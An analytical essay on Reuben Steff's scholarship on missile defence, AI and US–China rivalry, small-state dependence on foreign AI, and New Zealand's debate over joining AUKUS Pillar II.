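# Reuben Steff on AI, emerging technology and US–China strategic competition

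## Steff's career and his early work on nuclear deterrence and missile defence

Reuben Steff is a New Zealand scholar of international relations who writes on nuclear deterrence, military technology and the rivalry between the United States and China. His later work includes a 2020 edited volume on emerging technologies, including AI, and a 2025 book on New Zealand's position between the two powers. He began with missile defence and the question of how states respond when a rival acquires a new military technology, which he has studied ever since.

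Steff took a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Otago in Dunedin, completing the doctorate in 2012. He then spent two and a half years at New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. According to Georgetown University, which has hosted him as a visiting scholar, he worked first on counter-terrorism and transnational crime in the International Security and Disarmament Division, then in the Strategic Policy Division. By 2016 he was teaching at the University of Waikato in Hamilton, where he rose from lecturer to senior lecturer.

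Online biographies disagree about Steff's current post. The University of Waikato lists one current appointment, as a research associate of its institute for security and crime science, but the biography below still calls him a senior lecturer and covers his work only up to his 2020 books. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, also calls him a senior lecturer. The Australian Institute of International Affairs lists him as an assistant professor at Mendel University in Brno, in the Czech Republic. Its entry is probably the most recent of the three, since it includes his 2025 publications. Most likely, he has moved to Brno but kept a research tie to Waikato, and the older biographies have not been updated.

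### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Steff's early books belong to realism, the school of international relations that explains state behaviour mainly by power and the lack of any authority above states. Realists expect governments to watch the balance of power (the distribution of military and economic strength among states) and to react when it shifts against them. One reaction is balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces or partnerships to counter another state it sees as a threat.

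Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring too much harm in return. Between nuclear powers, the threat of retaliation has mattered most. In Ben Zala's account of Cold War reasoning, neither side will launch a nuclear first strike if each is sure that doing so will bring nuclear retaliation. So the size of an arsenal matters less than its second-strike capability, the part that could still be fired after a surprise attack. When both rivals have a secure second strike, they may reach strategic stability, in which neither has much incentive to strike first or to race for more arms.

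Missile defence can seem threatening to a rival, even though interceptors kill nobody. A defence too limited to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the rival had left after the defence's owner struck first. The rival cannot be certain that the owner has no such plan, so it arms as a precaution. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others feel less safe and they arm in response.

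A hypothetical example, not taken from Steff, illustrates how strong the effect can be. A state has 100 warheads, of which 20 would survive a first strike. Its enemy builds 15 perfect interceptors, which could stop only 15 per cent of the full arsenal but three-quarters of the survivors, leaving 5 to get through. To get 20 through again, the state would need 35 survivors, which would require 175 warheads at the same survival rate.

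A state that wants *R* warheads to arrive needs (*R* + *I*) / *s* warheads in all, where *I* is the number of enemy interceptors and *s* is the fraction of the state's arsenal that survives. Here each interceptor requires five more warheads. The state could also keep its arsenal at 100 and raise the survival rate from 20 to 35 per cent by moving missiles onto trucks or submarines, or it could fit decoys so that the interceptors miss. If it builds the 75 extra warheads instead and ever strikes first, 160 would get past the shield, compared with 100 before the shield and the extra warheads were built, so the shield's owner would be more vulnerable to the worst case.

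### Why the United States built its defences

In his doctoral thesis, *Deterrence, Global Security and the Long Road* (2012), Steff examined why the United States came to deploy a missile defence system. He traced a long dispute between two groups of American strategists. The Arms Control School held that security required the United States and the Soviet Union to accept that each could destroy the other, and therefore to ban missile defences. The Nuclear Warfighters thought missile defences were morally and strategically necessary. The Arms Control School seemed to have won in 1972, when the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against each other's long-range missiles.

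The victory lasted until 2001, when George W. Bush's administration announced that it would leave the treaty, arguing that the threat of retaliation might not restrain "rogue states" such as North Korea. Steff found that rationale questionable and concluded that deployment resulted more from mutually reinforcing factors inside the American state than from objective conditions abroad. He extended the history in *Strategic Thinking, Deterrence and the US Ballistic Missile Defense Project* (2014), which runs from Truman to Obama and describes how missile defence gained legitimacy in Washington by the late 1990s.

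The programme outlived the president who started it, as one would expect if its causes were largely domestic. In *This program will not be a threat to them* (2014), Steff and Nicholas Khoo, a political scientist at Otago, found that the Obama administration had changed the schedule and favoured different systems but stayed committed to the project. After talking to researchers at Washington think tanks, Steff gave external causes more weight than he had in his thesis. He wrote in the article *Game changer competition* (2016) that domestic interests played a part but that each side did believe it faced a real external threat. This view is more worrying, because a state that feels threatened is harder to talk out of arming than one that is satisfying a domestic lobby.

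### How Russia and China responded

Steff's second book on the subject, *Security at a Price* (2017), written with Khoo, turns to the other governments, with chapters on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. It argues that America's expansive missile defence policy eroded its own security and that of its allies. The book also contributes to a debate among realists. After 1991 the United States had no equal, and balance-of-power theory seemed to predict that other states would combine or arm against it. Many scholars saw little sign of this, and some saw only "soft" balancing, through diplomacy and international institutions. Khoo and Steff argue that "hard" balancing, with weapons, was under way in the nuclear field and that earlier writers had missed it. *Theories of Non-Balancing and Russia's Foreign Policy* (2017) also classes Russian policy under Putin as hard balancing.

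The theory changed between the two books. Raymond Omara, who reviewed the first, describes its approach as neoclassical realism, which explains state behaviour by domestic politics as well as the international distribution of power. The second uses neorealism, which explains it chiefly by that distribution. The two approaches are compatible here, because the United States could have built its shield for domestic reasons and Russia and China could have responded to it for international ones.

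Steff's 2016 article gives the fullest list of Russian and Chinese responses. Both governments suspected that the American systems could undermine their deterrents and would tighten American alliances around their borders. Russia fielded the Topol-M, a long-range missile whose re-entry vehicle can manoeuvre to evade interceptors, and the submarine-launched Bulava. It was also preparing a very heavy missile, the Sarmat. China deployed the road-mobile DF-31A, tested the DF-41, which could carry up to ten warheads, and began deploying missiles on submarines. Steff also saw signs that China was gradually changing its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In the illustration, trucks and submarines raise the survival rate, multiple warheads enlarge the arsenal, and manoeuvring makes each interceptor less effective.

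American missile defences also strained diplomacy with Russia. Russian officials said that future arms control agreements would have to limit these defences, and Washington refused. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, President Medvedev warned in 2011 that Russia would equip new missiles to penetrate defences and might withdraw from New START. The treaty, which limited each side's deployed strategic warheads, had been in force for only nine months.

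China also tested interceptors. Its interest in them had risen and fallen with America's since the early 1960s, which Steff took as evidence of action and reaction. The Atlantic Council draws a different lesson from Russian and Chinese defences, which it compares with American ones to test the claim that the American ones are uniquely destabilising. The comparison weakens that claim and makes Moscow's complaints look selective, since Russia keeps 68 nuclear-armed interceptors, but it does not show that American defences had no influence on Russia and China.

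### Would they have armed anyway?

Omara, a colonel in the US Air Force, reviewed the first book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and was not persuaded. He mainly objects that Steff gives a single technology too much influence over a complicated system. He argues that Russia would have renewed its nuclear weapons whatever the Americans did about missile defence, because those weapons kept it a great power when its economy and conventional forces were in ruins after the Soviet collapse. China, he says, was responding to Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, which showed every large military how far behind it had fallen. He also objects that much of the evidence for Russian and Chinese thinking came from news-aggregation websites. This last objection is serious because Steff's argument depends on what those governments believed.

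The best test of the dispute is *Defending the Homeland* (2020), a study that Congress ordered and the Pentagon commissioned from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories. Its source is hardly neutral, but it is detailed, and on Russia it mostly supports Omara. *Defending the Homeland* concludes that Russia would most likely have modernised even without an American homeland defence. It treats the SS-27, the Western name for Steff's Topol-M, as a probable replacement for an ageing Soviet missile first deployed in the 1980s. The size of the two forces also supports Omara's side. In 2020 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors and Russia had 1,447 deployed strategic warheads. If only a fifth of those warheads survived a first strike, about 289 would remain, and about 245 would still get through even if every interceptor destroyed one.

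Yet the same study contains the strongest evidence for Steff. It reprints Putin's speech of March 2018, in which he presented a new generation of strategic weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. He said that American defences, if left unanswered, would bring about "the complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential". Putin had every reason to blame someone else for the new missiles, and in December 2001 he had said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security. But Livermore also notes that strategic missiles take so long to develop and produce, and matter so much to deterrence, that states design them against the defences they think they may face in future rather than existing ones. This is much the security dilemma Steff describes, because forty-four interceptors are no danger to Russia, but several hundred with better sensors might be, and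 Moscow could not rule them out.

His case is stronger for China. In 2016 he put its arsenal at about 250 warheads, of which roughly 50 could reach the United States. If all 50 had survived a first strike, 44 perfect interceptors would have let 6 through. Real interceptors are far from perfect, and Livermore judged in 2020 that China could still overwhelm them, but China has less room for error than Russia. Zhao and Stefanovich (2023), in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship*, report that China regards American missile defence as a greater potential threat to its deterrent than any other American military capability. In 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence testified that China's nuclear modernisation was meant to ensure that it could retaliate after a first strike and get past missile defences.

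Omara's point about Desert Storm explains a good deal, but mainly about conventional forces. The increase there was larger, from 350 short-range missiles in 2002 to more than 1,250 ballistic and cruise missiles of various ranges in 2020, according to the Pentagon figures Livermore uses. Intercontinental missiles went from 20 to 100 over the same years. In January 2001, before Bush left the treaty, the Pentagon had already noted that China was developing new missiles, so the withdrawal cannot have started the programme. The Pentagon had also predicted that China would take steps to defeat an American missile defence.

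Steff's argument holds up only in a narrower form than the one in his books. Missile defence probably did not cause Russia or China to modernise, but it influenced what they built, especially decoys, manoeuvring warheads and hypersonic glide vehicles, and it gave both a reason to refuse limits. Livermore largely concedes this when it says that American defences influenced Russian and Chinese work on countermeasures.

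More recently, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, has argued that there is no race, because the United States has not modernised its strategic nuclear forces for decades while Russia and China have been building extensively. This imbalance is consistent with Steff's account. He holds that the United States built defences and that Russia and China responded with offensive weapons, so one would expect roughly this lopsided growth. The objection would weaken his account only if the growth had nothing to do with the defences.

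The claim in *Security at a Price* that missile defence left the United States worse off is harder to settle. Livermore found that Russian and Chinese reactions had not cancelled the main benefit, protection against a small North Korean attack, though it admitted that the system had never been used in combat and that its deterrent effect was difficult to measure. Steff had judged the gains against such states modest. The book's two smaller cases, North Korea and Iran, look weaker than the larger ones. Livermore could find no direct link between the timing of North Korea's tests and American deployments, although it thought the defences had almost certainly influenced North Korea's push for better missiles. Iran had not built an intercontinental missile.

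By 2016 Steff was writing about more than missile defence. *Game changer competition* also covers hypersonic missiles, shipboard lasers and electromagnetic guns, and describes a contest over the quality of weapons, whereas the Cold War contest had been over their number. Hypersonic missiles worried him most because they would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and because there was little defence against them, which would put each side under pressure to destroy the other's before launch. He suspected that in some cases technology was driving American strategy rather than the reverse. He advised New Zealand to use its reputation in disarmament to restrain the competition, perhaps by promoting a ban on testing hypersonic missiles or anti-satellite weapons.

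## AI, the US–China military balance and small states: his work of 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 Steff spent a week in Washington asking experts how new technologies would affect international security. His blog post about the trip, *Emerging Technologies* (2018), compares AI to nuclear weapons 80 years earlier. It describes both as technologies with such wide implications that no major state, and perhaps no minor one, could risk being left behind. Nobody had built a nuclear weapon by 1938, so the comparison forecasts AI's importance more than it describes what AI could already do.

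His reasoning starts from the data that governments, armies and companies leave on networks in almost everything they do. The state that makes sense of this data fastest gains an advantage over its rivals. An intelligence service might, for example, use AI to combine satellite images with stolen documents and map an enemy's space network, or to find the weak points of foreign politicians. In June 2018 he told the Asia Media Centre, a New Zealand news service, that AI was the most broadly disruptive of the emerging technologies and would speed up the others, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and manufacturing (*Winner of AI race will determine leader of 21st century*, 2018).

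Steff left open whether America's decentralised system or China's more hierarchical one would gain the edge. He was gloomier about the United States in the blog post. China had published a plan in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its government could direct ministries and companies together. No American official had authority over AI across departments. The Pentagon bought slowly and spent its budget increases on tanks and ships, while technology companies could earn more by selling to the whole world than to the Pentagon. Steff thought Washington might need a shock like the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 before it organised itself.

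American disorder has mattered less than he feared, at least for invention. By late 2026 American companies had the strongest public models, some months ahead of the best downloadable ones, which were Chinese. Military use is a separate matter, as Steff and his Waikato colleague Joe Burton show with the example of aircraft carriers in *Defence, Security and Emergency Response* (2018), a paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. Britain developed the first carriers in 1918 but wanted their aircraft only as spotters. The Japanese and American navies gained most from carriers because they turned them into mobile airfields. Black (2026) takes a similar view of AI in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, and expects its effect on the military balance to depend partly on organisation, culture and doctrine. If that is right, a lead of some months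 in models does not guarantee a military lead.

### New Zealand as a buyer

Steff was optimistic about AI in his own country, New Zealand. In earlier industrial revolutions it had to import machinery over vast distances, but he told the Asia Media Centre that AI would be available to buy "almost immediately on the international market". Some of the most innovative American AI companies consisted of a few people, so he saw no reason why New Zealand could not become a world leader in AI applications if it attracted talent and invested in research.

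Steff's paper with Burton goes further, suggesting that AI could separate national power from the size of a country's population and economy, an idea Steff had heard from more than one expert in Washington. Their main military example is the drone swarm, a large group of cheap machines that coordinate with one another. A single soldier might command a swarm that overwhelms a far more expensive weapon. However, the states that gained would be "high tech and high capital", and Steff and Burton doubted that New Zealand qualified. It had slipped from 13th to 22nd on the Global Innovation Index between 2012 and 2018, and its latest defence policy statement mentioned AI once. RNZ, the public broadcaster, reported in a summary of a December 2018 interview Steff's view that New Zealand's military was not ready to adopt AI as quickly as it would need to.

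He also had doubts about whether New Zealand would keep its access to advanced technology. According to the May blog post, written before the optimistic interview, high technology might become "a privileged offering" for states willing to support the supplier's interests if New Zealand's security and trade partners fell out with each other. Steff and Burton added that "key nations" might restrict AI software, which would damage New Zealand's interoperability, the ability of its forces to communicate and fight alongside others. They advised the government to protect its access through trade agreements and diplomacy, and thought it might even have to reconsider its vital interests.

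### The edited volume

Steff, Burton and Simona Soare, then an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, brought these questions together in *Emerging Technologies and International Security* (2021), which appeared in 2020 despite its copyright date. They based the book's structure on *Man, the State, and War* by the American realist Kenneth Waltz, which sorted explanations of war by level: human nature, the internal character of states, and the international system. The editors take these levels in reverse order. The first part covers the international system and the balance of power, and the second covers states, with chapters on political regimes, Russian information warfare and American drone policy. The third departs from Waltz. It deals less with human nature than with relations between the state and society, and its subjects include deepfakes and 3D-printed firearms.

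İlgi Doğa Albasar, who reviewed the book for the *Social Review of Technology and Change*, gives two reasons for this plan. It helps to show how international and local events affect each other, and it shows how technology weakens the boundaries between the levels. Albasar (2023) also places the book between two theories of technology. Technological determinists treat technology as an independent force that shapes societies, while their opponents hold that societies shape technologies and decide how to use them. This middle position partly answers Omara's complaint that Steff overstated the importance of a single technology.

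Chapter 4, by Steff and Khusrow Abbasi, examines the military balance between the United States and China. Albasar summarises it together with chapter 2, by James Johnson, and attributes the following arguments to the two chapters jointly. The American defence community expects AI to transform the distribution of power. People in Washington worry about falling behind China and want to keep the advantage of moving first. The popular comparison with the Cold War space race is misleading because that race had two contestants and the AI race has several. AI will narrow the gaps among the great powers, and between them and technologically advanced smaller states. Albasar does not say which chapter makes which argument. The worry about falling behind is close to the title of Johnson's chapter, "Emerging Technologies and the Chinese Challenge to US Innovation Leadership", and none of the other arguments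 can safely be credited to Steff and Abbasi alone.

This part of the book also treats AI as an enabler of many other systems, not as a weapon in itself. This is more careful than Steff's 2018 comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has one overwhelming use, whereas AI improves many existing activities by different amounts, so its effect on the balance of power is harder to measure.

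Steff alone wrote Chapter 3, "Artificial Intelligence: Implications for Small States". According to Albasar's summary, he warns that small states may wrongly believe that AI will be cheap and easy to obtain on the world market. They could then become too dependent on major powers and, in the long run, help create a bipolar system, in which two great powers dominate.

The illusion could lead to the bipolar system in a few steps. A government that expects to buy AI cheaply has little reason to train its own specialists or build its own data centres. It buys from an American or Chinese company, and its ministries and armed forces come to rely on the product. Changing supplier then becomes expensive, and the supplier's government can attach conditions. If many small states buy AI this way, they end up in two technological camps.

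Steff criticises a belief here that is very close to what he told the Asia Media Centre in 2018. The chapter gives more weight to the doubt he had mentioned in passing that May. It also qualifies the claim that AI will narrow the gap between great powers and smaller ones, because a small state that rents AI gains capability but not control.

In an interview for Line of Defence's *Academic Spotlight* from about late 2020, Steff discussed dependence more generally. He called for more self-reliance in fertiliser, fuel and medicines, and said it was "incredibly risky" to assume that the cheapest foreign supplier would always deliver. His list did not include AI, but the argument is the same.

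### Access to AI in 2026

Events in June 2026 tested the warning. On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complied by disabling the models worldwide, but called the order disproportionate (ABC News, 2026; Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*).

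A user in Auckland therefore had the models for about three days and then lost them for nearly three weeks. The order applied by nationality, so on its face it also covered a New Zealander living in California. The company switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

The episode supports Steff's warning about dependence, but not his expectation that suppliers would use it to reward states that took their side. A technical weakness reportedly prompted the order, which applied to foreign nationals in general, with no reported exception for allies. That is less sinister than political pressure but in one respect worse for New Zealand, because loyalty would not have kept the models available. It may also happen again, since an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare* described the government's new arrangements for advanced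 models as a licensing system in practice. Two days after access began to return, Tarre (2026) reported in *Five Eyes warns AI heightens cyber risk & sovereignty* that technology leaders in Australia were worried about relying on foreign AI vendors.

Downloadable Chinese models are the best evidence for Steff's earlier optimism about cheap, accessible AI. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can use the model, and no foreign government can switch it off. In November 2026 the cybersecurity news site *The Record* described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The report found that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. But downloading a model secures only that version, and its developer may not publish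 the next one.

Armed forces have less choice than companies. The same congressional report calls Chinese models a security risk and recommends keeping them out of federal contract work. New Zealand belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and could hardly run its military networks on software that its main partner distrusts. In reply to an information request in May 2026, the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) said the only AI tool it had approved for all staff was Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The tools it allowed for restricted research included ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E 2, which are also American. Steff's 2018 view has held up fairly well for New Zealand businesses, but the chapter 3 warning is closer to the truth for the defence force.

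A small state can try to reduce its dependence by making itself useful. In 2018, Steff suggested that New Zealand survey its partners to find technologies they wanted but had no time to develop, and then supply them. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes small states that have done something similar by embedding themselves in AI supply chains and helping to shape the rules. Alternatively, a small state can join a partner's programme, as New Zealand did in July 2026 when it entered an American project to speed up the use of AI in warfighting (*Otago Daily Times*, 2026). AUKUS Pillar II, which Steff later recommended, would be another such programme. These programmes make access more secure by tying the small state more closely to one supplier, so they manage the dependence he described without removing it.

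### AI and nuclear deterrence

Steff is a scholar of nuclear deterrence, but in 2018 he said little about how AI would affect it. He suggested in one line of the blog post that a state might use data to track every American submarine. He gave the larger role to quantum computers, which he thought might one day reveal the position of every enemy submarine, missile silo and bomber, with "momentous" implications for strategic stability. This overstates what quantum computers could do. They might break some kinds of encryption, but they cannot collect data that no sensor has recorded, and a submarine that keeps radio silence leaves little to decrypt.

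In their paper, Steff and Burton consider deterrence from the small state's side. They argue that AI systems suited to fighting a stronger opponent would offer "great deterrent capabilities" to countries like New Zealand. Presumably these systems would deter an attacker by threatening losses too heavy to accept, as a swarm of cheap drones might threaten a few expensive ships. Steff and Burton do not say who the attacker would be or how many drones it would take, so this is more a suggestion than a worked argument.

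Missile defence, his earlier subject, shows why better tracking would matter. In the illustration used above, a state has 100 warheads, 20 survive a first strike, and 15 perfect interceptors leave 5 to get through. If AI helped the attacker find more of the hidden missiles, so that only 10 warheads survived, the interceptors could stop all of them. Either advance alone would still let some warheads through: 10 if the attacker had better sensing but no interceptors, and 5 if it had interceptors but only the old sensing. To get 20 through again, the state would need (20 + 15) / 0.1 = 350 warheads, twice as many as with the old sensing, and each additional interceptor would require ten more warheads instead of five.

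The result depends heavily on the assumption that every interceptor hits. If each had a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and the defender fired two at each of five warheads and one at each of the other five, nearly four of the ten would get through on average. The chance of stopping all ten would be below 1 per cent. An attacker would be reckless to rely on those odds, but doubt about how well the sensors and interceptors work would still worsen the security dilemma described in Steff's early books.

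Researchers disagree about how seriously to take such scenarios. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the same realist premises as Steff and argues that a state could use AI to dominate its rivals militarily. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in such claims, including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike. Chang (2021), in an MIT doctoral thesis on AI and the US–China balance, criticises the debate for its imprecise concepts and scarce data. That criticism fits Steff's 2018 writing, which lists possibilities without estimating how likely they are.

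Fear of a disarming capability could be dangerous even if no state ever acquires one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that states might take destabilising action to forestall a rival's AI breakthrough. It proposes that they give each other guarantees, backed by mechanisms in computer hardware, that their AI projects will not undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. There were no comparable guarantees for missile defence once Washington had refused to limit it.

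AI could also cause a war by accident. *Artificial Intelligence and Modern Warfare*, a preprint on strategic stability, points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, and to less time for decisions. Steff worried that hypersonic missiles would shorten decision times too, and in 2018 he and Burton expected AI to accelerate the pace of conflict. This danger seems nearer than a disarming strike because it requires only that officers under pressure accept a mistaken warning, whereas a disarming strike would require finding every submarine.

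### Albasar's objections and the Maven system

Albasar admires the book but notes that it promises to show the limits of mainstream theories and then, especially in its first part, relies on a realist framework. Albasar adds that ideas such as the balance of power have lost some of their meaning now that hybrid, proxy and guerrilla warfare dominate the discussion. This criticism has some merit. Steff himself had observed in 2018 that private companies were leading the new technologies, and that year Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. But when the Commerce Department issued its order in June 2026, Anthropic objected but complied, as a realist would expect when a state considers its security at stake.

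The review's other complaint is that much of the military AI in the book was not yet fully in use, which left parts of the discussion hypothetical. This was a fair criticism of the discussion of drone swarms but too broad for AI as a whole, because Steff and Burton had already noted in 2018 that American forces were using Maven in Iraq and Syria.

By 2026 Maven had a much larger role. *Newsweek* reported in November that the system, now supplied by the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is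 no evidence that its software was at fault.

If those reports are right, they also show that Steff and Burton were wrong about how commanders would respond to AI. The two had warned that AI can fail in unexpected ways, but they expected commanders to be too cautious and to resist its recommendations, whereas the officials describe people who trusted it too much. Albasar's complaint still partly applies to the balance of power. Iran is far weaker than the United States, so the speed at which Maven found targets there is little evidence of how a war with China would go, since both sides would have such systems.

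## The case for New Zealand joining AUKUS Pillar II, 2023 to 2025

In 2018 Steff advised New Zealand to protect its access to advanced technology through trade agreements and diplomacy. By 2023 he had a particular agreement in mind, AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. New Zealand bans such vessels from its waters and ruled out taking part in Pillar I from the start. Pillar II covers advanced non-nuclear military technology, including AI, and in principle other countries can join it.

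### How New Zealand came to consider it

Pillar II first covered AI, cyber, quantum technologies and undersea capabilities. By March 2023 the partners had added hypersonics, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing, according to the foreign ministry briefings in MFAT's *AUKUS proactive information release 2 August 2024* (2024). Early projects included developing autonomous underwater vehicles and testing quantum devices for navigation. The partners were also adding AI to the Poseidon, according to RNZ's *More details revealed about New Zealand interest in joining AUKUS security pact* (2024). New Zealand had just bought four of these submarine-hunting aircraft.

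The Pacific historian Marco de Jong (2024) reported in *New details on early AUKUS talks* that New Zealand officials met to discuss AUKUS on the day it was announced. The prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said that the pact "in no way changes our security and intelligence ties" with its three members or with Canada. In March 2023 her Labour successors said they were willing to explore Pillar II. In *Losing the Pacific to the Anglosphere*, de Jong (2024) wrote that the defence and foreign ministers reportedly disagreed about it, and before that October's election Prime Minister Chris Hipkins said he would prefer "some other arrangement". The National-led coalition that took office after the election was keener. In January 2024 its officials wrote that they were "actively looking" for ways to take part and expected a formal decision that year.

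### Keeping up with allies

Steff made his case in April 2023 in *The Strategic Case for New Zealand to Join AUKUS*, an article for the magazine The Diplomat. He wrote that reaction in New Zealand had been "overwhelmingly negative", and he wanted to start a proper debate.

He begins with interoperability. He reasonably assumes that New Zealand's closest military partners are adopting the Pillar II technologies and that forces with incompatible systems cannot work together. He goes much further when he predicts that, outside Pillar II, the defence force "will literally not be able to keep up in the field" or use allied communication channels, and that its troops will become a liability. He also expects New Zealand's diplomats and intelligence agencies to lose access to intelligence shared through Five Eyes, and says the country may eventually be out of the arrangement altogether.

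The milder part of this could happen with the Poseidon. If the three partners gave their aircraft common software that combined sonar readings from several planes, New Zealand's crews could still fly alongside and talk by radio, but they would contribute less to the search.

Government briefings suggest that such a risk exists. In 2023 officials saw "potentially significant" implications for military and intelligence interoperability. In a May 2024 briefing, they said that taking part was "key to securing long-term interoperability with close defence partners" in some areas, according to RNZ's *Joining Aukus could be "key" to continuing to work with allies* (2024). The government redacted the names of those areas. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II update and next steps* (2024) shows that officials were still analysing the risks of staying out in October 2024. Steff was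 therefore more certain than officials have been in any material they have made public.

Steff's claim about Five Eyes is weaker. The foreign ministry advised ministers to say that AUKUS "does not conflict with our existing Five Eyes arrangements", though this diplomatic talking point does not guarantee that New Zealand's place is safe. But Canada was also outside AUKUS, and all five countries already cooperate on defence science through The Technical Cooperation Program. In the 1980s the United States suspended New Zealand from ANZUS, their defence treaty with Australia, over its anti-nuclear policy, yet New Zealand stayed in Five Eyes. Declining an optional technology programme seems a smaller offence. In Steff's favour, officials describe New Zealand as "very much a net beneficiary" of Five Eyes, so it has more to lose from a cooler relationship than its partners do.

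Pillar II is also not the only way to stay compatible. *New Zealand should rethink its pivot towards the US* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, warns that the government may be undervaluing the technology it can get through its existing security relationships. By August 2026 Canada and New Zealand were working together on defence innovation outside Pillar II, according to The Strategist's *Canada, NZ focus on mission-driven technology. AUKUS Pillar Two should, too* (2026).

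In a 2025 interview with the news site BusinessDesk, Steff said there might be "very little competition" between militaries that had integrated the most advanced technologies and those that had not, and recalled cavalry riding against tanks in the First World War. New Zealand would almost certainly fight a major war as a small part of a coalition, so its forces would need to be useful to the other members. The cavalry comparison suits a country that has to fight a better-equipped enemy alone. Having the technology would not be enough either, as Steff's own example of Britain's early aircraft carriers showed. RNZ reported in 2024 that the defence force did not have enough mechanics to service its new Poseidons, and Pillar II would not supply more mechanics.

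De Jong argues that interoperability is a reason not to join, because the two pillars depend on each other and Pillar II technologies will become integral to the systems that deliver and control nuclear weapons. Pacific peoples still live with the effects of nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, Kiribati and French Polynesia, and he doubts they would find the label "non-nuclear" meaningful. Their governments call climate change the greatest threat to their security and want less military activity in the region. New Zealand has built its influence by supporting those priorities, and de Jong thinks it would lose that influence by joining.

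De Jong's evidence about what Pacific governments think of New Zealand joining is thin. The leaders of Samoa and the Cook Islands acknowledged New Zealand's right to decide and called for open discussion, which he interprets as polite disapproval. He may be right, but Fiji's prime minister had openly backed AUKUS. Steff gives a partial answer in his 2023 article, where he argues that compatible equipment would help the defence force respond to regional disasters as extreme weather gets worse. Pacific governments might welcome that help and still object to the nuclear connection.

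### AI and the economy

Steff's economic argument starts from the premise that AI is becoming a critical part of modern economies. Writing soon after the release of GPT-4, which he found astounding, he called the systems of the time "merely the amoeba of the AIs to come", a judgement that has held up well. He predicts that rejecting Pillar II would reduce New Zealand's access to vital technology, and that its living standards might keep falling relative to its peers'.

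The argument is weakest where it moves from a military programme to the civilian economy. A New Zealand hospital or dairy company buys AI from commercial suppliers without needing a defence pact. Steff's later journal article, *The strategic case for New Zealand to join AUKUS Pillar 2* (2024), makes the more modest claim that membership may act as "an economic accelerator" for the country's budding technology industry. This is more plausible because Australian defence firms gained preferential access to the American market through AUKUS, and officials in Wellington saw possible openings for New Zealand companies.

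Some companies had already found openings. Rocket Lab, which launches from Mahia in New Zealand, held many Pentagon contracts, and the United States had designated New Zealand part of its National Technology Industrial Base. The government had done little to find out what New Zealand firms could gain. In September 2024 defence officials said they had not consulted industry or academics about taking part, although a briefing in May had said they were engaging with both (RNZ's *Industry, academics not yet consulted on AUKUS Pillar Two* (2024)).

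Angela Woodward, who works on treaty verification, raises the most practical objection, though she does not oppose joining. In *Should New Zealand Join AUKUS Pillar II?*, written for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network in September 2024, she points out that nobody has publicly calculated what the technologies would cost or how much trade with China New Zealand might lose. The government's later briefings do not supply these figures. In October 2024 officials wrote that participation would need "considerable and ongoing investment" but published no amount. In its July 2025 briefing, *AUKUS Pillar II*, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence said that the government had set aside no money because it had not decided whether to join.

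What the money would buy is also uncertain. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* reports that the programme has no dedicated funding at any stage of technology development. Britain had replaced its entire Pillar II team, losing people who knew the programme and the industry. If the founders have trouble turning research into equipment, New Zealand, as a late and junior member, should not expect much soon.

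In his 2024 article, Steff responds to a different objection, that New Zealand has no expertise to offer the three partners. Officials broadly agree with him that it does. The defence ministry found overlaps between what the country could contribute and Pillar II's work on undersea technology, electronic warfare, quantum computing, cyber and AI. These overlaps make it more likely that the partners would want New Zealand to join, but they don't answer Woodward's questions about what it would have to pay or give up.

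### Two technological spheres

Steff also calls AUKUS "an insurance policy". He expects the world to divide into technological spheres, in which countries rely on either American or Chinese systems and follow the rules that come with them. A country that buys its 5G network from one side, for example, will find it hard to switch later.

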